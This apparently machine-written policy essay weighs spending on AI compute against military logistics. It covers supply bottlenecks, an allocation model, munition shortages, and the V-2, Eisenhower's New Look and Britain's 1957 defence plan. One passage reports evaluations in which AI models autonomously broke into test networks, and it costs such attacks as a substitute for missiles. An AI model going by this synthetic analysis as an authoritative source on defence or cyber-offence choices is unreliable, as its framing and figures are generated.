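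The government can use Title III to pay for new factories, which would address the shortage itself. According to the law firm Pillsbury, President Trump authorised its use in April 2026 for grid equipment, large energy projects and fossil fuels. The October announcement offered up to $150 million for oil refineries, and Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported that the latest money was for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. In *The Defense Production Act* (2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow criticises presidents of both parties for using the Act to subsidise favoured industries. This criticism would also apply to an AI programme, because a president could describe almost any power station as necessary for AI, and therefore for defence.

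### Where AI and weapons need the same things

A private AI developer can outbid a shipyard without a priority rating because it can pay more for faster delivery, which a shipyard on a fixed budget can rarely do. In the Carnegie model, each day's delay costs the owner of a 100-megawatt data centre about $1.5 million. The owner could therefore pay double for a $5 million transformer and still gain if it arrived four days sooner.

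This makes conflicts likely, but it is hard to find a documented case of an AI order delaying a particular ship or missile. The Congressional Research Service's summary of how recent presidents have used the Act covers Covid-19 supplies, munitions for Ukraine, minerals and energy, and includes no dispute between AI and arms orders. The overlap also varies widely between inputs.

**Grid connections.** Data centre developers often wait longer for a grid connection than for the building itself. Existing shipyards and ammunition plants already have connections, so competition with data centres would mainly affect new or expanded sites. No data centre is known to have taken a weapons plant's place in the queue.

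Military and AI demand for gas turbines overlaps directly. The LM2500, which General Electric developed from an aircraft engine, drives the US Navy's destroyers, and another version generates electricity for data centres. The very large turbines in power stations are different machines, but their blades need some of the same specialised casting as those in jet engines. A large AI order could therefore slow the production of military engines, although there is no documented example yet.

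**Transformers.** Arms factories need the huge transformers that connect data centres to the grid, although weapons do not contain them. The armed forces need few of them, so a DO rating should normally be enough to secure their supply. Most of the delays would fall on power companies and their customers. Again, there is no documented conflict with an arms plant.

**Advanced packaging** joins an AI processor to its memory on a single base, and most of it happens in Taiwan. Most weapons can use older chips, which rarely need it, so the main competitors for this capacity are other buyers of AI chips, including the Pentagon if it wants its own. Rental prices for AI chips rose in early 2026, which suggests that the chips were already scarce.

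**Memory.** The fast memory in AI systems takes roughly three times as much factory capacity per bit as ordinary memory. When manufacturers switch production to it, ordinary memory becomes scarcer and more expensive for everyone, including the makers of radars and missiles. A missile needs very little memory, so its maker can usually afford the higher price. It would be more serious if a manufacturer stopped making an old type of chip that a weapon's design depended on. There is no documented case of AI demand stopping weapons production in this way.

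**Critical minerals.** Gallium goes into military radars and some of the efficient power supplies in data centres, and China produces nearly all of it. Rare-earth magnets go into missiles, disk drives and cooling fans. Data centres and ammunition both use copper, as did the Manhattan Project and the shell programme. For gallium and rare earths, Chinese export controls are a more obvious danger to arms makers than demand from AI, which is partly why the Pentagon's 2027 request includes money for minerals. No AI project appears to have kept a weapons maker from getting these materials.

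The most serious conflict is probably over skilled workers, particularly electricians and welders. Data centres need many electricians, and the power stations and pipelines that serve them need welders. Shipyards need both. A shipyard electrician can move to a building site quite quickly. Welders need long training before they can work on a submarine's hull, so a yard that loses one cannot easily hire a replacement. Shipyards have had trouble finding workers for years, partly because of low pay and an ageing workforce. It would be difficult to show how much of the shortage AI has caused, and there is no documented count of workers who have left shipyards for data centres.

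### A 10-gigawatt programme

If the government built 10 GW of AI data centres in three years, they would cost about $410 billion at Van Nieuwerburgh's price, or 1.2% of a year's GDP. Running them continuously would take about 88 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, roughly 2% of US generation.

The United States added about 50 GW of generating capacity in 2025, but most of it was solar panels and batteries. Solar panels produce only about a quarter of their maximum output on average, and batteries store electricity without generating any. Supplying 10 GW around the clock from solar power would take about 40 GW of panels, plus storage. Gas plants could supply it with far less capacity, but the 8.8 GW that companies planned for 2027 would not be enough, and the companies wanted it for their own projects.

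If Van Nieuwerburgh's projection is right, private developers would be building an average of about 23 GW a year at the same time. Spread over three years, the government's programme would add about 3.3 GW a year, or 15%, to that. If the government bought or rented sites that companies were already building, it would need much less extra equipment, but those companies' customers would lose the compute.

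The number of workers is harder to estimate. At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, buildings and power infrastructure account for about $130 billion of the cost. Suppose that wages on site take 15% of the $130 billion, that each worker costs $150,000 a year, and that half of the workers are electricians. The programme would then need:

$130 billion × 0.15 ÷ $150,000 = 130,000 worker-years

of which 65,000 would be electricians' work. This leaves out the people who build the power stations and transmission lines.

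| Time allowed | Electricians needed each year | Share of all US electricians |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 65,000 | 8% |
| Three years | 22,000 | 2.7% |
| Six years | 11,000 | 1.4% |

The United States has about 800,000 electricians, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of jobs to grow by roughly 8,000 a year. Even the three-year programme would need nearly three years' worth of that growth at once, and the one-year version would need about eight years' worth. Most of the extra electricians would have to come from other work, such as housing, factories, private data centres or shipyards.

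How many workers would leave shipyards for data centres depends heavily on where the government builds. A data centre near a submarine yard would compete directly for local workers, while one several hundred miles away would compete less, although construction electricians often travel for well-paid jobs. The government could also pay shipyards enough to match the data centres' wages, which would raise the price of each ship but might keep the workers.

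More time would help most with the electricians, because apprentices could finish training and the same workers could move from one site to the next. But officials would probably choose the one-year version if they believed a rival was only months behind.

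## Compute or logistics: how to compare what each adds to military strength

When an electrician leaves a submarine yard to wire a data centre, the armed forces get compute sooner and a submarine later. Whether that makes the country stronger depends on how much military strength each would add, when each would be ready and how long each would last.

### The allocation rule

A government that wants the most military strength from a fixed budget should divide it so that the last dollar spent on compute adds as much strength as the last dollar spent on logistics. If another $1 billion of compute would raise its chance of winning a war by 0.2 percentage points, and another $1 billion of spare parts would raise it by 0.3, it should move money from compute to spare parts. Extra parts add less as the worst shortages disappear, and the government should stop moving money when the two gains are equal.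 Even someone who expects AI to transform war could want the next billion spent on parts if the armed forces already have plenty of compute.

Economists often describe such choices with a CES function, short for constant elasticity of substitution:

M = [aC^((s−1)/s) + (1 − a)L^((s−1)/s)]^(s/(s−1))

M is military strength, C is compute and L is logistics, including stocks of ammunition. The weight *a*, between 0 and 1, is the importance of compute, and *s* measures how easily compute and logistics can replace each other. When *s* is close to 0, they are like trucks and drivers, and more of one adds little without more of the other. When *s* is very large, an army short of one can use more of the other instead. When *s* is 1, the function becomes M = C^a × L^(1−a).

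One more unit of compute adds strength in proportion to aC^(−1/s), and one more unit of logistics in proportion to (1 − a)L^(−1/s). Dividing each by its price gives the strength per dollar. Setting the two equal gives

aC^(−1/s)/P_C = (1 − a)L^(−1/s)/P_L

and therefore

C/L = [(a/(1 − a)) × (P_L/P_C)]^s

where P_C and P_L are the prices of a unit of compute and a unit of logistics. The table applies this to a $100 billion budget. Unless the row says otherwise, the weights and prices are equal.

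| Case | Spent on compute if *s* is 0.5 | Spent on compute if *s* is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights and prices | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| Compute has a weight of 0.8 | $67 billion | $94 billion |
| Compute has a weight of 0.2 | $33 billion | $6 billion |
| The price of compute halves | $41 billion | $67 billion |

If compute can easily replace logistics, a government should spend nearly everything on whichever is better. Otherwise, it needs a good deal of both, even when one matters four times as much as the other.

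The last row is less obvious. At the rate Epoch AI reports, the price of compute halves in a little under three years. If *s* is high, cheaper compute is a reason to spend more on it, but if *s* is low, the armed forces get the compute they need for less and should spend the savings on supplies.

A lopsided budget also does more harm when *s* is low. Suppose an even split is best and the government instead spends $80 billion on compute and $20 billion on logistics. It loses 10% of the military strength it could have had if *s* is 2, and 36% if *s* is 0.5. A government that does not know *s* therefore has some reason to avoid a very uneven split.

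The formula gives the best ratio of compute to logistics in the armed forces' total stock, which can differ a lot from the best ratio for this year's purchases. If an even split is best and they already have $80 billion of compute and $20 billion of logistics, the next $60 billion should all go to logistics. The Pentagon can rent compute from American companies, which own an enormous amount of it, while some of the Pentagon's missile stocks are low. The next dollar could therefore be worth more in missiles, even if compute deserves a large share overall.

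### Waiting times and working lives

Neither compute nor logistics helps in a war that starts before it is ready. Suppose war has a 10% chance of starting each year, and the government needs four years to build data centres, train a model and put it to use. The chance that no war starts in that time is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If the yearly chance is only 2%, it is about 92%.

Logistics can be just as slow. *Last Rounds?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimates that about 52 months pass between a budget proposal for missiles and the last delivery. The chance of peace lasting that long is 63%, slightly lower than the chance of it lasting until the compute arrives. Spare parts that arrive within a year have a 90% chance of arriving before a war starts. Compute would have to add about 37% more strength per dollar than those parts to make up for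 its later arrival.

Equipment also has to last until the war. CSIS assumes a 20-year shelf life for missiles, and its paper *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* gives 30 years for ships and aircraft. If the chance of war starting is 10% each year, equipment that takes T years to arrive and lasts N years has a 0.9^T × (1 − 0.9^N) chance of being in service when the first war starts.

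| Purchase | Years until ready | Working life | Chance that the first war starts while it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 4 | 5 years | 27% |
| Missiles | 4.3 | 20 years | 56% |
| Ships | 7 (assumed) | 30 years | 46% |

Replacing chips gets cheaper over time, so they may be a better buy than they first seem. If chips become 30% more cost-effective each year, buying the same amount of compute four times over 20 years costs only about 36% more than buying it once, leaving out electricity and interest. These repeat purchases raise the chance of having the compute when war starts to 58%, about the same as for missiles. This works only if the same amount of compute remains useful, which is unlikely in a race.

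Data centres can also do civilian work in peacetime, which missiles cannot. CSIS points out that ships and aircraft are highly visible and so help to deter an attack. The calculation leaves out the value of weapons that prevent a war without ever being used.

### The case for compute: a decisive lead

The strongest claims for compute imply that *a* is close to 1. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and time to dig in, but the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a 20-to-30-year lead in technology such as guided weapons and tank sights.

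His argument has three steps:

1. Superintelligence would supply the equivalent of billions of scientists and engineers.
2. They would compress decades of military research into a few years.
3. A country that was a year or two ahead in AI would therefore be decades ahead in weapons.

He thinks the leader might even be able to find and destroy a rival's nuclear forces. He considers it plausible that a lead of "mere months" would be enough if AI progress became very fast.

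The Gulf War is also evidence for the value of logistics. Before the ground war, the United States spent about six months moving more than 500,000 troops and their supplies to the region. The coalition's advantage also depended on weapons that factories had already built in quantity, and a better missile that existed only as a design would have been of little use in 1991.

Aschenbrenner answers that AI would run the factories too. He imagines robot factories multiplying until they can make millions of interceptors and billions of drones. Spending on compute would then strengthen logistics as well, and a government that wanted more ammunition in the long run might do best to buy chips first. But existing factories and workers would have to build the first robots, and a war could start before those robots had produced much. He acknowledges that unknown limits of science and "many frictions"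 could slow the process.

Cyberattack needs much less new hardware, and AI has recently become far better at it. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Less than eight months later, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a much harder network in every completed run, without human help. The institute had followed many of the usual defensive practices and had not deliberately left a way in.

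Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The previous version, GPT-6 Astra, needed 42.6 hours and $429, and an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the UK's AI Security Institute had not seen in its earlier test networks.

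At the median price, 1,000 such attacks would cost $168,000. A single JASSM, an American long-range air-to-ground missile, costs $2.6 million. Modern supply systems depend on ordinary company networks, so hacking a port operator or a railway could delay an enemy's ammunition. Compute can therefore partly replace munitions against such targets.

The comparison is too favorable to compute in some ways. The $168 leaves out the cost of training the model. The test network had no active defenders, a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, and OpenAI's safeguards were off. A port can also restore its computers from backups, while a destroyed crane takes much longer to replace. But AI is quickly getting better at cyber tasks. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber task AI could do reliably was doubling every 4.7 months, down from an estimate of 8 months in November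 2025. Newer models have since exceeded that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

### How long a lead lasts

Rivals have been catching up quickly. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the best closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. The Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on short cyber tasks and from about seven months earlier on simulated attacks. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Open models had not yet had time to match the big improvements of April 2026, so the test could not show whether they would catch up as fast again.

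Rivals can catch up without spying on the armed forces. Elbaum (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that an adversary need only collect the reasoning of the publicly released models that the Pentagon's systems depend on. A government could make this harder by keeping its best model secret, but it would then lose the customers who help pay for commercial models.

A lead of four to seven months is much shorter than the 52 months it takes to get a batch of missiles. If the leader has to build new weapons to use its advantage, the rival will probably have a similar model before factories deliver many of them. A short lead is more useful for attacking networks or planning operations, where a model can have an effect within days.

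But six months can make a large difference in ability when progress is fast. In 2026, it was nearly enough to go from breaking into a weak network to breaking into a strong one. People who assume a very high *r* in the contest model expect the same gap in time to produce a much larger gap in power.

### The case for logistics: what runs out in a war

In 2026 the United States fought an air and missile war with Iran in which some of its best weapons ran low within weeks. CSIS studied seven important types of missile and estimated that the armed forces might have used more than half of their pre-war stocks of four of them in the first 39 days of fighting, before a ceasefire began. In another analysis, it estimated that they had used about half of their stocks of three types and about a third of the rest. Stocks are secret, so CSIS estimated them from budget documents and press reports. By either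 estimate, the forces had enough left for the war with Iran, and the greater danger is that they would run short in a later war with China.

Delivery, as well as stock, limited what American forces could use. American ships fired more than 1,000 Tomahawk missiles, possibly nearly all of those available in the region. Ships cannot yet reload these missiles at sea and must return to port, so more missiles in an American warehouse would not have helped them quickly. In 1942, shipping similarly limited the size of the army that the United States could support overseas.

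Interceptors for THAAD, a ground-based defence against ballistic missiles, are especially scarce. The United States has eight THAAD batteries, each holding 48 interceptors when full. It fired more than 150, enough to empty three batteries, during a 12-day war between Israel and Iran in 2025, and it fired more in 2026. The manufacturer can make 96 a year and plans to raise this to 400. Even so, the Pentagon will not have replaced the interceptors fired in 2026 until the end of 2029, according to the Washington Examiner's *Rebuilding US munitions stockpiles used in Iran war could take years*.

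Only some munitions are easy to replace with others. A guided bomb costing less than $100,000 carries the same 1,000-pound payload as the $2.6 million JASSM missile, but the aircraft dropping it has to fly much closer to the target. Once American forces had destroyed much of Iran's air defence, they could mostly use the cheap bombs. But CSIS found no good substitute for the interceptors that stop ballistic missiles.

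AI might reduce the number of interceptors that an army needs, for example by helping to find launchers before they fire. Iran launched more than 500 ballistic missiles in the first four days of the war, and its launch rate had fallen by 90% after a week. If attacks on launchers caused part of that fall, good intelligence saved interceptors, though it could not have stopped the missiles already in the air.

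War games of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan suggest larger shortages. A 2023 CSIS report based on such games concluded that the United States would run out of key munitions within a week, according to Hvylya's *The Taiwan Problem Hidden Inside the Iran War*. The result covers particular weapons and depends on how the designers expected both sides to fight. Forces that ran out of long-range missiles could continue with shorter-range ones, though they would probably lose more aircraft and ships. Long-range anti-ship missiles are the clearest worry because, although the war with Iran used few of them, CSIS expects existing stocks to shrink quickly in a war with a strong navy.

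Repair delays limit military strength even in peacetime, because an aircraft that cannot fly adds none, however good the software that plans its missions. Diana Maurer of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, says that ships, aircraft and vehicles across the US armed forces face long maintenance delays and shortages of parts and trained mechanics. *Pentagon Using AI to Address Weapon System Readiness Challenges* (Luckenbaugh, 2026) reports that smaller shares of them are ready for missions as a result. GAO's *Air Force Readiness* (2026) found that delays at the Air Force's three main repair depots had increased considerably since 2019.

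Despite these shortages, spending more on logistics may not do much good right away. CSIS argues that "the immediate problem is not money, but time", because missiles arrive two to four years after the Pentagon signs a contract. If a factory is already at full capacity, extra money this year mostly adds to the backlog of orders, unless it also pays to expand the factory. Shortages are a better argument for buying steadily over many years than for a sudden increase.

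### The diffusion argument

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that countries gain power from a new technology mainly by spreading it through their economies. GovAI's *Book Talk* (2024) summarises the book, which draws on past industrial revolutions. On this view, a country that trained the world's best AI model could gain less from it than a rival whose factories and supply depots made better use of a slightly worse one.

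*Engines of power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2023) applied a similar argument to armies, using the history of electricity. Ding and Dafoe predicted that because electricity, like AI, was a general-purpose technology, its military effects would be widespread but slow and would come partly through better factories.

Electricity helped armies most with lighting, power and especially communications, not with the death rays and other wonder weapons that popular writers expected in the late nineteenth century. The main inventions came between the 1860s and 1880s, but even leading armed forces did not widely adopt important military uses until just before the First World War. The US Navy could have begun using radio in 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it fully, partly because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on board. The US Army paid an electrician-sergeant about $40 a month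 when a civilian with similar skills could earn about $100.

Ding and Dafoe tested the argument by comparing Britain with Russia. Britain had a strong electrical industry and entered the First World War with good military communications. Russia had no leading electrical companies and depended on imported parts. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, the Germans could learn the Russian army's marching orders from its messages, and they captured 100,000 men. Russia did much better with submarines, which needed a smaller group of specialists, so general backwardness is a less likely explanation for its failure with electricity.

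Ding and Dafoe expect AI to bring larger gains in communications, intelligence, decision support and logistics than in weapons. In the CES function, this means a low *s*, because AI improves what the armed forces already have. Their view also suggests a different AI budget, because diffusion needs usable data, trained staff and enough inference for many users, none of which a giant training run provides by itself. Chessen and Martell use Ding's work to argue for public education in AI and for local offices to help small businesses adopt it.

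Scholars disagree about whether this would help the leader or its rivals. Michael Horowitz suggested in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) that commercial AI might spread quickly to armed forces around the world and limit the advantage of moving first. Ding and Dafoe reply that buying a technology is much easier than using it well, so a strong civilian industry can preserve a country's lead. In *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, Bego (2026) expects China and smaller countries to be better placed in the races to spread AI and find uses for it than in the race to build the best models.

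Electricity is only one case, and AI may spread faster because an AI agent can write the software that connects it to an army's records, whereas people had to redesign factories around electric motors. The cyber tests also show that a model can have direct military value almost as soon as training ends. Electricity's slow timetable fits supply depots and repair yards better, because people there have to change how they work.

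### AI in supply and repair

The US armed forces already use AI in logistics. The Maven Smart System, which all US combatant commands use to analyse intelligence and operations, now also handles data on logistics, readiness and supply chains, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). The Pentagon's AI chief said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems. Replacing them may save staff time, but the number of systems replaced does not measure how much faster supplies arrive.

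Predictive maintenance uses sensors and past records to estimate when a part will fail, so mechanics can replace it beforehand. *How AI Is Helping the Military Predict Failures* (2025) reports significant time savings in early programmes but notes that detailed figures for the services are not public. In August 2026 the Air Force was still in the early stages of experimenting with the technology, according to DefenseScoop (2026). The benefits are plausible, but the allocation rule needs a figure and none has been published.

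In a passage quoted by The Cipher Brief, the GAO pointed out that those benefits are limited because maintenance depends on having enough skilled people and available parts. Suppose that 60 of 100 aircraft can fly. Of the other 40, 15 are waiting for parts, 15 are waiting for mechanics, and 10 have faults that software could have predicted. Software that prevented half of those faults would make five more aircraft ready, a gain of 8%. If a new aircraft costs $100 million, that is like getting $500 million of aircraft for the price of the software. But even perfect prediction would add only ten aircraft, and the other 30 would still need parts or mechanics.

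The first few million dollars spent on AI in a repair depot could therefore be excellent value, while the next billion might add very little. Software that predicts failures also needs far less compute than training a frontier model. The potential benefits to logistics are a good reason to connect depots to existing models, but they do little to justify a training programme costing 1% of GDP.

### Which assumptions decide the answer

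The largest disagreement is over the chance that a lead in AI would be decisive. Suppose $100 billion spent on logistics would raise a country's chance of winning a war by 10 percentage points. Suppose also that the same money spent on compute would raise it by 40 points if an AI lead proved decisive and by 2 points if it did not. Compute is then the better buy if the chance of a decisive lead is above about 21%.

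The 21% threshold depends heavily on the other assumptions. It falls to 8% if factories are so busy that the logistics money adds only 5 points, and rises to 47% if the armed forces are so short of supplies that the money adds 20 points. If the compute takes four years and the supplies take one, the threshold rises from 21% to 31%.

These calculations assume that the country still has its lead when war starts. If a single programme buys a six-month lead and the rival then catches up, the chance that war starts in those six months is only about 5%. The government could keep paying to stay ahead, but then it should count every year's spending, not only the first year's. It could also use the lead to coerce or disarm its rival before the rival caught up, but that prospect would give the rival a reason to attack first.

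A government that doubts AI will be decisive could still justify spending several billion dollars on AI for cyber operations and better maintenance, because companies have already paid to train the models. To justify spending $330 billion a year on compute instead of missiles and repairs, it would have to believe that the extra compute would give it a much larger advantage than existing models do, and that it could use that advantage before rivals copied it.

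## When states put a new weapon ahead of conventional forces

Governments have favored a new technology over conventional forces before. In 1943 Nazi Germany put its V-2 rocket ahead of all other arms production. In 1953 the United States began to cut its army and rely more on nuclear weapons, and Britain made a similar choice in 1957. Germany got very little for its money. The United States got a strong deterrent fairly cheaply, but later had to rebuild some of the forces it had cut.

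### Germany's V-2

The German army began working on rockets around 1930, hoping they would outrange its heaviest guns. In 1936 the army's commander approved the missile later called the V-2, which was meant to carry a one-ton warhead 270 kilometres. The artillery officers behind it thought its sudden appearance would demoralize an enemy.

The Germans also thought they were in a race. In December 1939 Walter Dornberger, who ran the German rocket programme, argued that France, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union were working hard on long-range rockets and that Germany was only a few years ahead. The historian Michael Neufeld, in *Hitler, the V-2, and the Battle for Priority, 1939-1943*, found that Dornberger had no intelligence to support his belief in a big American programme. Hitler seems to have shared that belief, and by early 1943 he was worrying about how to defend against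 American rockets.

Hitler was unenthusiastic at first. In November 1939, when the army was short of ammunition, he cut the V-2 programme's steel from 6,000 tons a month to 2,000. The army was already building a factory for the missile, which needed 9,000 construction workers, although the V-2 had never flown. He approved production in December 1942, less than three months after the first successful flight, and in June 1943 he put the V-2 ahead of every other weapon. Dornberger admitted that making enough electronics for it would harm the radar programme.

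Neufeld estimates that the whole effort cost about 2 billion marks. That was a little over 1% of German output in a single wartime year, about the same share as the whole Manhattan Project took in the United States. The German air force's V-1 flying bomb was much simpler and carried a warhead of about the same size. The figures below come from the US Strategic Bombing Survey's *Aircraft Division Industry Report* (1947), except for the last row, which is calculated from the others.

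| | V-1 | V-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of work to build one | 800 | 7,500 for the thousandth |
| Number built | about 30,000 | about 6,000 |
| Number that landed in Britain | about 6,000 | about 1,000 |
| People killed or injured there | about 60,000 | about 25,000 |
| Hours of work for each person killed or injured | 80 | 300 |

The last row leaves out missiles that failed or that the British shot down. Counting all 7,500 V-1s launched at Britain raises the V-1's figure to 100 hours, still only a third of the V-2's.

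Germany fired about 3,000 V-2s at its enemies, carrying roughly 3,000 tons of explosive in total. The Allies dropped 481,400 tons of bombs on Germany in the second half of 1944 alone, so the V-2 campaign delivered about as much as Allied bombers dropped, on average, in a little over a day. Neufeld thinks the army could have foreseen this, because a small number of rockets with ordinary warheads could never have had an effect in proportion to their cost.

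The V-2 also did little to tie down Allied forces. It arrived faster than sound and nobody could shoot it down, so the Allies spent little on trying. *The Myth of the German “Wonder Weapons”* (Neufeld, 2020) contrasts this with the V-1, which drew far more effort because fighters and guns could stop it. The US Eighth Air Force attacked V-1 launching sites more than 200 times before 10 June 1944.

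The best-known estimate of what Germany gave up to make V-1s and V-2s is that producing them in 1944 and 1945 cost the same as 24,000 fighters. An unsigned history on the site Weapons and Warfare attributes this calculation to the Strategic Bombing Survey. That many fighters would have been a large addition to the nearly 40,000 aircraft of all kinds that Germany built in 1944.

Germany probably could not have used the fighters. By September 1944 Allied bombing had cut the main synthetic plants' output of aviation fuel from 175,000 tons a month in April to 5,000, and the air force was short of trained pilots. The survey's own report on aircraft found that the missiles took little directly from the aircraft industry, though they sometimes disrupted its supplies of materials and workers. More radar, or more fuel plants earlier in the war, might have been more useful than the fighters. The value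 of what a government gives up depends on what its forces are shortest of at the time.

The survey was also less dismissive of the V-2 than Neufeld is, suggesting that London might have fared very differently if Germany had started a year earlier with ten times as many rockets. Neufeld answers that the V-2 came too early rather than too late. Ballistic missiles became decisive only once they had nuclear warheads and much better guidance. By then the engineers were working for the countries that had defeated Germany, and those countries gained perhaps a decade of progress from German spending.

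These costs exclude the people whom the programme worked to death. In the spring of 1943, its managers decided to use concentration-camp prisoners, and Neufeld's documents show that Dornberger agreed willingly. After a British air raid that August, production moved into tunnels near Nordhausen. *“Wonder Weapons” and Slave Labor* (Neufeld, 2020) describes how prisoners slept in the tunnels while blasting went on day and night. By the end of the winter, 3,000 had died, and the SS had sent another 3,000 sick or dying prisoners to other camps, where they also died.

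Neufeld attributes at least 10,000 deaths at the Nordhausen camps to the V-2, about twice as many as the rocket's strikes caused. He thinks work on the V-2 elsewhere may have killed up to 10,000 more people.

### Eisenhower's New Look

When Dwight Eisenhower became president in January 1953, the United States was spending about 14% of GDP on defence. He expected the rivalry with the Soviet Union to last for decades and feared that spending this much would damage the economy. His advisers disagreed about which danger should take priority. According to minutes of an October meeting published by the State Department, one side accepted a sound economy was essential but wanted to meet the necessary costs of security before anything else.

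The National Security Council (1953) adopted the new policy on 29 October, with the Treasury Secretary and the budget director taking part. The policy aimed to meet the Soviet threat without seriously weakening the American economy. Officials would treat atomic weapons as a normal part of the country's forces and rely on the threat of nuclear retaliation for much of what large armies had done. In a January 1954 speech quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Massive Retaliation*, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles described the goal as "a maximum deterrent at a bearable cost".

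Nuclear weapons looked cheap because the US government had already built the plants that made them, and because a bomber crew could threaten more destruction than an entire army, whose soldiers needed pay, food and housing every year. Between 1953 and 1960, the US stockpile grew from a little over 1,000 warheads to more than 18,000, while the armed forces shrank by about a million people.

Eisenhower wanted to cut defence spending by almost a third and expected allies in Europe and Asia to supply more of the ground troops, according to The National Interest's *How Eisenhower Reshaped the Joint Chiefs and U.S. Military Strategy*. Time's *National Affairs* reported that his budget director had trimmed the 1954 defence budget from $41.5 billion to $38 billion, mostly through bookkeeping, and planned to reach $35 billion the next year with real cuts. Even the Air Force had to expand less than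 it had planned.

The Army lost the most, shrinking from about 1.5 million soldiers in 1953 to 1.1 million in 1955, while its share of military spending fell from nearly 40% to about a quarter. The Air Force's share rose from about a third to well over 40%, and the Navy's stayed at a little over a quarter. According to an account on Weapons and Warfare, the cuts removed six Army divisions, 15 Air Force wings and 300 Navy ships, and left the forces well below the level the Joint Chiefs thought safe.

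General Matthew Ridgway, the Army's chief of staff, told a Senate committee that the United States should have stronger land forces. Hackett writes in *The General and the President* (1989) that Ridgway thought massive retaliation militarily unsound and immoral. Ridgway left in 1955 after one two-year term, as did Admiral Robert Carney, the head of the Navy, who had also objected. According to The National Interest, Eisenhower complained that the two men did not realise they had "a boss".

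Ridgway's military objection was that the threat would become less credible as the Soviet Union built its own bombs. If each side could destroy the other, an American president would hesitate to start a nuclear war over a small attack, and without enough soldiers he might have no other way to respond. His successor, Maxwell Taylor, agreed and called for "flexible response", meaning forces able to fight at any level. Taylor also tried to win back funding by giving the Army a larger nuclear role. The Army bought missiles and reorganised its divisions for an atomic battlefield, but dropped the new divisions within a few years because they were too hard to command and too weak for ordinary fighting.

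John F. Kennedy adopted flexible response after he became president in 1961. The Army grew from about 860,000 soldiers that year to 970,000 in 1964, and from 14 divisions to 16. In a thesis at the London School of Economics, Lethcher connects the generals' discontent with the defeat of Eisenhower's vice president, Richard Nixon, in the 1960 election. Nixon lost the popular vote by about 0.2 percentage points, so the quarrel may have affected the result, but many other factors could have too.

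Kennedy kept building missiles while he added the extra soldiers, and the economy grew fast enough for the defence burden to keep falling. The United States could therefore strengthen its conventional forces without much difficulty. It also still had conscription and most of its army, and training a soldier takes months, much less time than building a ship.

It is harder to say whether the New Look was a mistake. Defence spending fell to 9.3% of GDP by 1960, though the end of the Korean War would have lowered it anyway. The threat of retaliation may be one reason the Soviet Union did not attack Western Europe, but nobody knows whether it would have attacked a less heavily armed opponent. Eisenhower also kept out of large ground wars after Korea. The stronger army that Kennedy built made it easier for Lyndon Johnson to send half a million troops to Vietnam.

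### Britain's 1957 white paper

Britain had two reasons to change its forces in 1957. Its finances were weak, and missiles seemed likely to replace piloted aircraft. The defence minister, Duncan Sandys, concluded that Britain could not protect its people from a nuclear attack and would have to prevent one by threatening to strike back. He told Parliament to treat his white paper, or policy statement, as a five-year plan (Hansard, 1957).

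The old plans would have cost £1.7 billion in 1957–58. Sandys cut that to £1.483 billion, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Behind Britain's New Defense Policy*. The £217 million saving was about 1% of British GDP, the same share as a $330 billion programme in the United States today. Britain would take its last conscripts in 1960 and end conscription in 1962, and its forces were to shrink from about 700,000 people to 375,000.

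A smaller force saved less money than one would expect from these numbers, because a volunteer army has to offer better pay. By February 1958 the government had to find savings of about £100 million just to keep spending level, according to Hansard (1958). Wages, prices and military pay were rising, officers who lost their careers needed compensation, and American cash aid was ending.

The aircraft industry suffered heavily. Airminded's *The H-bomber will always get through* lists cancelled projects including the SR.177, an interceptor with both a rocket and a jet engine, and the P.1121, a large supersonic fighter. The government also planned to abolish Fighter Command, the part of the air force that had defended Britain in 1940, but later relented. The Labour opposition accused Sandys of "undue dependence on the ultimate deterrent" in an amendment recorded in Hansard (1957), and also complained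 that the government had kept changing its mind about defence for years.

Britain did not yet have some of the weapons the plan depended on. It had nuclear bombers, but it first tested a hydrogen bomb in May 1957, the month after Parliament debated the plan. Blue Streak, the missile meant to replace the bombers, was still in development. In February 1959 Sandys told Parliament that the plan was making much progress and needed no new policy (Hansard, 1959). A little over a year later the government cancelled Blue Streak as a weapon, after spending more than £60 million on it. The missile needed fixed launch sites and took so long to fuel that a Soviet attack could have destroyed it on the ground.

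Britain then arranged to buy Skybolt, an American missile that British bombers could carry. The United States cancelled Skybolt in December 1962 because it was expensive and kept failing its tests. The Americans had other missiles, but Britain had nothing else to extend the life of its deterrent. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan persuaded President Kennedy to sell Britain Polaris missiles, which it fitted with its own warheads and put in its own submarines. The first of these submarines went on patrol in 1968, 11 years after the white paper.

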